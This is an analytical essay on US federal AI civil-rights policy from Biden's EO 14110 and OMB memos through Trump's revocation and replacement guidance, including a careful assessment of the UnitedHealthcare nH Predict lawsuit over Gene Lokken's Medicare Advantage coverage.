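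OMB had asked for advice on purchasing when it released the memo, and the coalition and seven other groups replied on April 29. Their central request, in The Leadership Conference's *The Center for Civil Rights and Technology's Comments to OMB* (2024), was that every AI system an agency bought comply with M-24-10 and the order. They wanted OMB to draft contract language giving agencies access to data and models for testing. Vendors would disclose the limits of their systems and promptly report any harm, and outside auditors would check their compliance. A vendor that missed its benchmarks for reducing harm could face penalties or lose the contract.

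The coalition was more practical here than it had been in 2023. It still insisted that no system in use should be discriminatory, but it also told agencies to ask vendors how they defined acceptable performance and to set benchmarks in the contract. This let agencies decide case by case what counted as proof, although a weak benchmark could make a biased system look compliant.

OMB issued its purchasing memo, M-24-18, on September 24, 2024. Under the memo, as quoted by Friedler and Selbst, agencies "must ensure their AI acquisitions comply with the risk management requirements" of M-24-10 when a system affects rights or safety. This requirement largely met the coalition's central request and was firmer than the recommendations Biden had asked for in the order.

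### What agencies delivered under section 7

The Justice Department held its first meeting of civil rights officials on January 10, 2024, within its 90-day deadline. In an account that Upturn (2024), a research and advocacy group, dates to January 11, the department wrote that the officials had met the day before. The heads of the EEOC and the CFPB attended, so independent regulators took part even though Biden could not order them to. The participants discussed enforcement and promised to keep working together.

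The officials met again on April 3, when they heard how the Justice Department was carrying out M-24-10, and on July 10. The fourth meeting was on October 9, according to the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Rights*.

By the July meeting, agencies reported that they had completed all of the order's 180-day tasks on schedule. The Justice Department listed the results:

- HUD had issued guidance confirming that the ban on housing discrimination applies to AI used in tenant screening and housing advertisements.
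- The Labor Department had issued guidance for federal contractors on equal employment law, for which the order had allowed a full year.
- The agriculture and health departments had published guidance and principles on AI in public benefits.

The health department had also issued a final rule under the Affordable Care Act. It requires covered organizations to take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and other tools to support decisions about patient care. This rule went furthest, of the items on the department's list, toward a new legal duty outside the government. The housing and hiring documents explained existing laws.

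The Attorney General's report on criminal justice took longer. The Justice Department sent Biden a shorter version on October 29, 2024, the day it was due, and finished the full text on December 3. *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) covers facial recognition, license plate readers, forensic analysis, predictive policing and tools that estimate a defendant's risk. It recommends independent third-party testing where possible, regular audits, and public notice. It advises against using AI output as the only basis for decisions as serious as an arrest or the length of a sentence. It also urges agencies to reconsider uses whose risks they cannot effectively reduce.

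These recommendations address many of the concerns the coalition and its allies had raised about policing. But the legal disclaimer, much like the one on the AI Bill of Rights, makes them non-binding and says they are not government policy, so local police could ignore them. Federal police had to follow M-24-10, whose deadline had passed two days before the full report came out. In its compliance plan, the Justice Department wrote that it was starting a program to measure how its rights-impacting AI performed in real settings and was still working on a final policy for facial recognition. When Biden left office on January 20, 2025, the requirement to stop using non-compliant systems had been in effect for seven weeks.

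## The revocation of January 2025 and the coalition's position since

Donald Trump revoked EO 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The revocation is one line, section 2(ggg), in *Executive Order 14148* (Trump, 2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda. He gave reasons only for the list as a whole, saying that diversity programs had corrupted federal institutions, Biden's border policies had endangered Americans, and "climate extremism" had driven up inflation. The text mentions AI only in the title of Biden's order.

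The same list includes EO 14091, a 2023 order on racial equity. Friedler and Selbst point out that M-24-10 had used that order's definition of algorithmic discrimination. Trump also told the heads of two White House policy councils to review the actions agencies had taken under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

Trump gave his reasons on AI three days later in EO 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and that some existing policies were holding back American innovation. He made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He did not name any provision of EO 14110 that had held anyone back, which makes the claim hard to test. M-24-10 did create work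 for agencies and the companies selling to them, but Trump did not estimate how much.

The operative sections of EO 14179 order a review and rewrite of AI policies, although the order is worded as revoking them. Three White House advisers had to identify actions taken under EO 14110 that hindered the new policy, and agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise M-24-10 and its companion memo on purchasing, M-24-18. Neither of Trump's orders cancelled the two memos, so agencies were still formally required to stop using AI that failed the minimum practices until OMB replaced the memos on April 3, ten days late.

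### "An incredible mistake"

Wiley responded on January 21, between the two orders. Her statement, which The Leadership Conference published under the heading "Abuse of Power Reigns", is a general protest against Trump's first day. It opens with his pardons for the attack on the Capitol, then covers birthright citizenship, gender, diversity programs and drug prices. In the one paragraph about AI, she called Biden's order "a necessary step" and its revocation "an incredible mistake" that made it possible for companies' AI to "run unchecked".

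She also warned that if government agencies adopt AI without safeguards, people could unfairly lose access to housing, health care or financial aid. This concern fits the order, whose firmest civil rights provision was about agencies.

Wiley's argument about companies is less direct. She repeated the coalition's point that federal purchasing sets an example for every developer, which is plausible because a vendor may prefer to sell one well-tested product to everyone. But the requirements were still new, and she gave no example of a company that had changed a commercial product because of them.

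The paragraph on AI does not repeat her 2023 call for legislation. This was a missed opportunity, since Trump had just revoked the order without Congress.

### Gene Lokken and UnitedHealthcare

Wiley's only example was a private insurer's decision. She said UnitedHealthcare had denied Gene Lokken "lifesaving care" because an algorithm "inexplicably determined he wasn't worth it". His estate and other patients and their families are suing the company in federal court in Minnesota. The court has yet to decide the claim that Wiley presented as fact.

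Lokken lived in Wisconsin and had a Medicare Advantage plan, which is Medicare coverage provided by a private insurer under a government contract. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), he fell at home in May 2022, at 91, and broke his leg and ankle. He spent about a month in a nursing facility without physical activity, began to improve, and started physical therapy. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care there from July 1 to July 20. It then stopped, telling him that more days in the facility were "not medically necessary", and rejected his appeals. His family paid between $12,000 and $14,000 a month to keep him there until he died on July 17, 2023.

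According to this account, the insurer refused to pay for care that Lokken continued to receive. The refusal was a heavy burden on his family, but it differs from denying him lifesaving care, and the account does not blame it for his death. Other plaintiffs' stories are closer to Wiley's description. Jackie Martin returned home after a denial and died three days later. Carol Clemens left her facility because the insurer would not pay, and had a brain bleed six days later.

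The algorithm is nH Predict, made by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. The plaintiffs allege that it predicts how long a patient will need care by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients. They also allege that managers set a target of keeping nursing home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, and disciplined or fired employees who departed from the predictions. If this is true, the software's estimate would in practice have decided when payment stopped, though an estimate of how long someone needed care is different from a judgment that he "wasn't worth it".

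The complaint's account of Lokken's treatment does not describe any prediction that nH Predict made about him. The plaintiffs say the company refuses to release such reports because it considers them proprietary. A more serious weakness is the claim that the software has a 90 percent error rate, which the plaintiffs base on their belief that patients who appeal win more than 90 percent of the time. They also say that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to do so, so the success rate of appeals cannot be used as the error rate for all denials. The 0.2 percent figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces.

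UnitedHealth denies that AI makes these decisions. Its lawyers wrote in a footnote to *Defendants’ Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that physicians apply Medicare's rules to determine whether a stay is necessary and how long it should last. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that the tool is a guide that helps the company tell families and caregivers what care a patient may need. The spokesperson said the company does not use it for coverage decisions, according to *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Both sides could be partly right, because a physician may sign every denial and still follow the software's estimate nearly every time. Only internal records and testimony are likely to show whether that happened.

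Three weeks after Wiley's statement, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let part of the case go ahead. Its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law preempts them, meaning that it displaces state law on the same subject. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because the court can resolve them by reading the insurance documents, in which the company had promised that its clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. Judges must assume at this stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the court did not find that an algorithm had made any of those decisions.

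The plaintiffs have since won access to more of the evidence. Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* that in March 2026 a magistrate judge granted, at least in part, six of their seven categories of requests for information. In May the magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. The order also set an approximate trial-ready date of December 6, 2027. These dates may move, because at a hearing on September 1 Elkins extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others, according to the minutes of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026).

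Three days later, UnitedHealth Group filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026). The company admitted that it did not cover Lokken's care after the denial, but rejected the allegations about nH Predict and argued that the court should not certify a class. As of that filing, more than four years after the insurer stopped paying, no court had decided whether the software played any part in his case.

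### Would Biden's order have reached the insurer?

EO 14110 could not have helped Lokken, because UnitedHealthcare ended his coverage 15 months before Biden signed it. It would probably have done little for a later patient in the same position. M-24-10 covered AI that agencies used themselves or had others use on their behalf, and OMB had declined to extend it to organizations receiving federal grants. A private insurer deciding whether to pay for a nursing home stay is not an agency, even when Medicare provides the money. A Medicare Advantage insurer arguably acts on the government's behalf, but M-24-10 did not list such insurers among those it covered.

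The order directed the health secretary to plan for the responsible use of AI in health care, including in the administration of benefits. That planning might eventually have led to rules for insurers, but the order itself imposed none.

Lokken's case is also an awkward example of the "discriminatory AI systems" in Wiley's statement. None of the seven original claims is for discrimination. The plaintiffs are elderly, but they accuse the company of breaking its promises and cutting costs, not of treating them worse than younger patients or using software that was less accurate for some groups.

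Law separate from EO 14110 governs such decisions. UnitedHealth's lawyers argued in 2024 that Medicare's standards already govern when an insurer must cover nursing care, how it decides, and "even whether AI can be used". They had a reason to describe the federal rules as thorough, because they wanted the state law claims dismissed. But those standards rest on Medicare law, and revoking EO 14110 did not repeal them. The estate's two remaining claims rest on contract law and did not depend on the order either.

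For companies in general, the revocation removed less than the phrase "run unchecked" implies. Laws against job, housing and credit discrimination applied to automated decisions before Biden's order and still applied after its revocation. The clearest check on companies that ended with the order was the requirement that developers of the most powerful models share safety test results with the government. Ending it was a real loss of oversight, though those results would not have shown whether an insurer's software was treating patients fairly.

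### What OMB kept and what it cut

Wiley's warning about the government's own AI is easier to test, because OMB published its replacement for M-24-10 ten weeks later. The new memo, M-25-21, is about a third shorter. It merges rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into one "high-impact" category that covers mostly the same systems. Comparing the two texts, Friedler and Selbst found more continuity than they had expected. Agencies still have to:

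- test high-impact AI before using it, and monitor it afterwards;
- assess its effects, with an independent review;
- train the people who operate it;
- give people a way to appeal;
- publish lists of their AI uses.

An agency must also still "safely discontinue" a high-impact system that does not comply.

The companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, came out the same day. It says contracts "must ensure compliance" with the minimum practices for high-impact AI. This requirement preserves much of what the coalition asked for on purchasing in April 2024.

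Congress deserves part of the credit, because the two statutes behind M-24-10 required OMB to issue guidance with or without EO 14110. One of them, the AI in Government Act, also required that guidance to address bias and civil rights. Trump's 2020 order on government AI, which neither he nor Biden revoked, mentions civil rights too. However, OMB seems to have kept the minimum practices largely by choice, since the instruction to set them had come from Biden, and a later director could weaken them.

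The cuts mostly affect the people about whom AI helps make decisions. For example, OMB no longer requires the department to notify a veteran when its software helps deny his benefit claim, or to offer him an opt-out. He can still appeal, but he may not know that software was involved, which makes it harder to argue that the software was wrong. OMB also removed election systems and many education uses, including decisions on student aid, from the list of AI it presumes to be high-impact. Financial aid was among the things Wiley had warned that people could lose.

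The rules on discrimination are also weaker. OMB dropped the instruction to reduce harmful disparities, including lawful ones, and the words "equity" and "bias" do not appear in M-25-21. Agencies now test "where feasible" for harmful effects, including those that may violate civil rights law, and make "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst acknowledge that some of these cuts could be ordinary editing, but they think OMB probably meant to narrow the protections.

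Later that month Trump declared in EO 14281 that disparate impact liability "violates our Constitution", which made the narrower wording matter more. Friedler and Selbst say his position misstates current law. If the department found that its software wrongly rejected Black veterans' claims more often than white veterans', though nobody intended this, under M-24-10 it would have had to reduce the gap. An official who follows M-25-21 and accepts Trump's view of the law could conclude that there is no violation to correct.

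The coalition's response was more measured than Wiley's statement in January. In *New Trump Administration AI Guidance Leaves Civil Rights Behind*, Wildgen, a communications manager at the Leadership Conference, granted that the memo was "strong in some areas" and that it reaffirmed a commitment to trust, safety and fairness, but objected that it left out explicit language on civil rights enforcement and transparency. She is largely right about civil rights, although the definition of high-impact AI still includes effects on them. She is half right about transparency, because the notice to individuals is gone but the public lists remain. It was unclear at the time whether OMB would keep asking agencies to report risks in those lists.

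Her case would have been stronger if she had identified the deleted provisions. Much of her article is instead about Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency and reports that it was using AI to choose spending cuts and to look for disloyal federal workers. Those reports raise the question of whether agencies will follow M-25-21, which comparing its text with M-24-10's cannot answer. M-25-21 protects people only if agencies follow it, and neither memo gives the public a right to sue when they don't.

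### State laws and Congress

From the summer of 2025 the coalition also had to defend state regulation of AI. Republicans in Congress tried to use that year's budget bill to block it for ten years. The Leadership Conference opposed this, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Later in July Trump ordered agencies to avoid buying what he called "woke AI", a label the coalition rejected.

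In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt many of them. He singled out a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, claiming it might force AI models to produce false results. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so he still needed the courts or Congress to override them.

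Preemption particularly threatens the coalition's aims because, by the end of 2025, Congress had passed little that could replace the state laws. It had enacted neither a general privacy law nor the comprehensive civil rights legislation for AI that Wiley called for on the day Biden signed his order.
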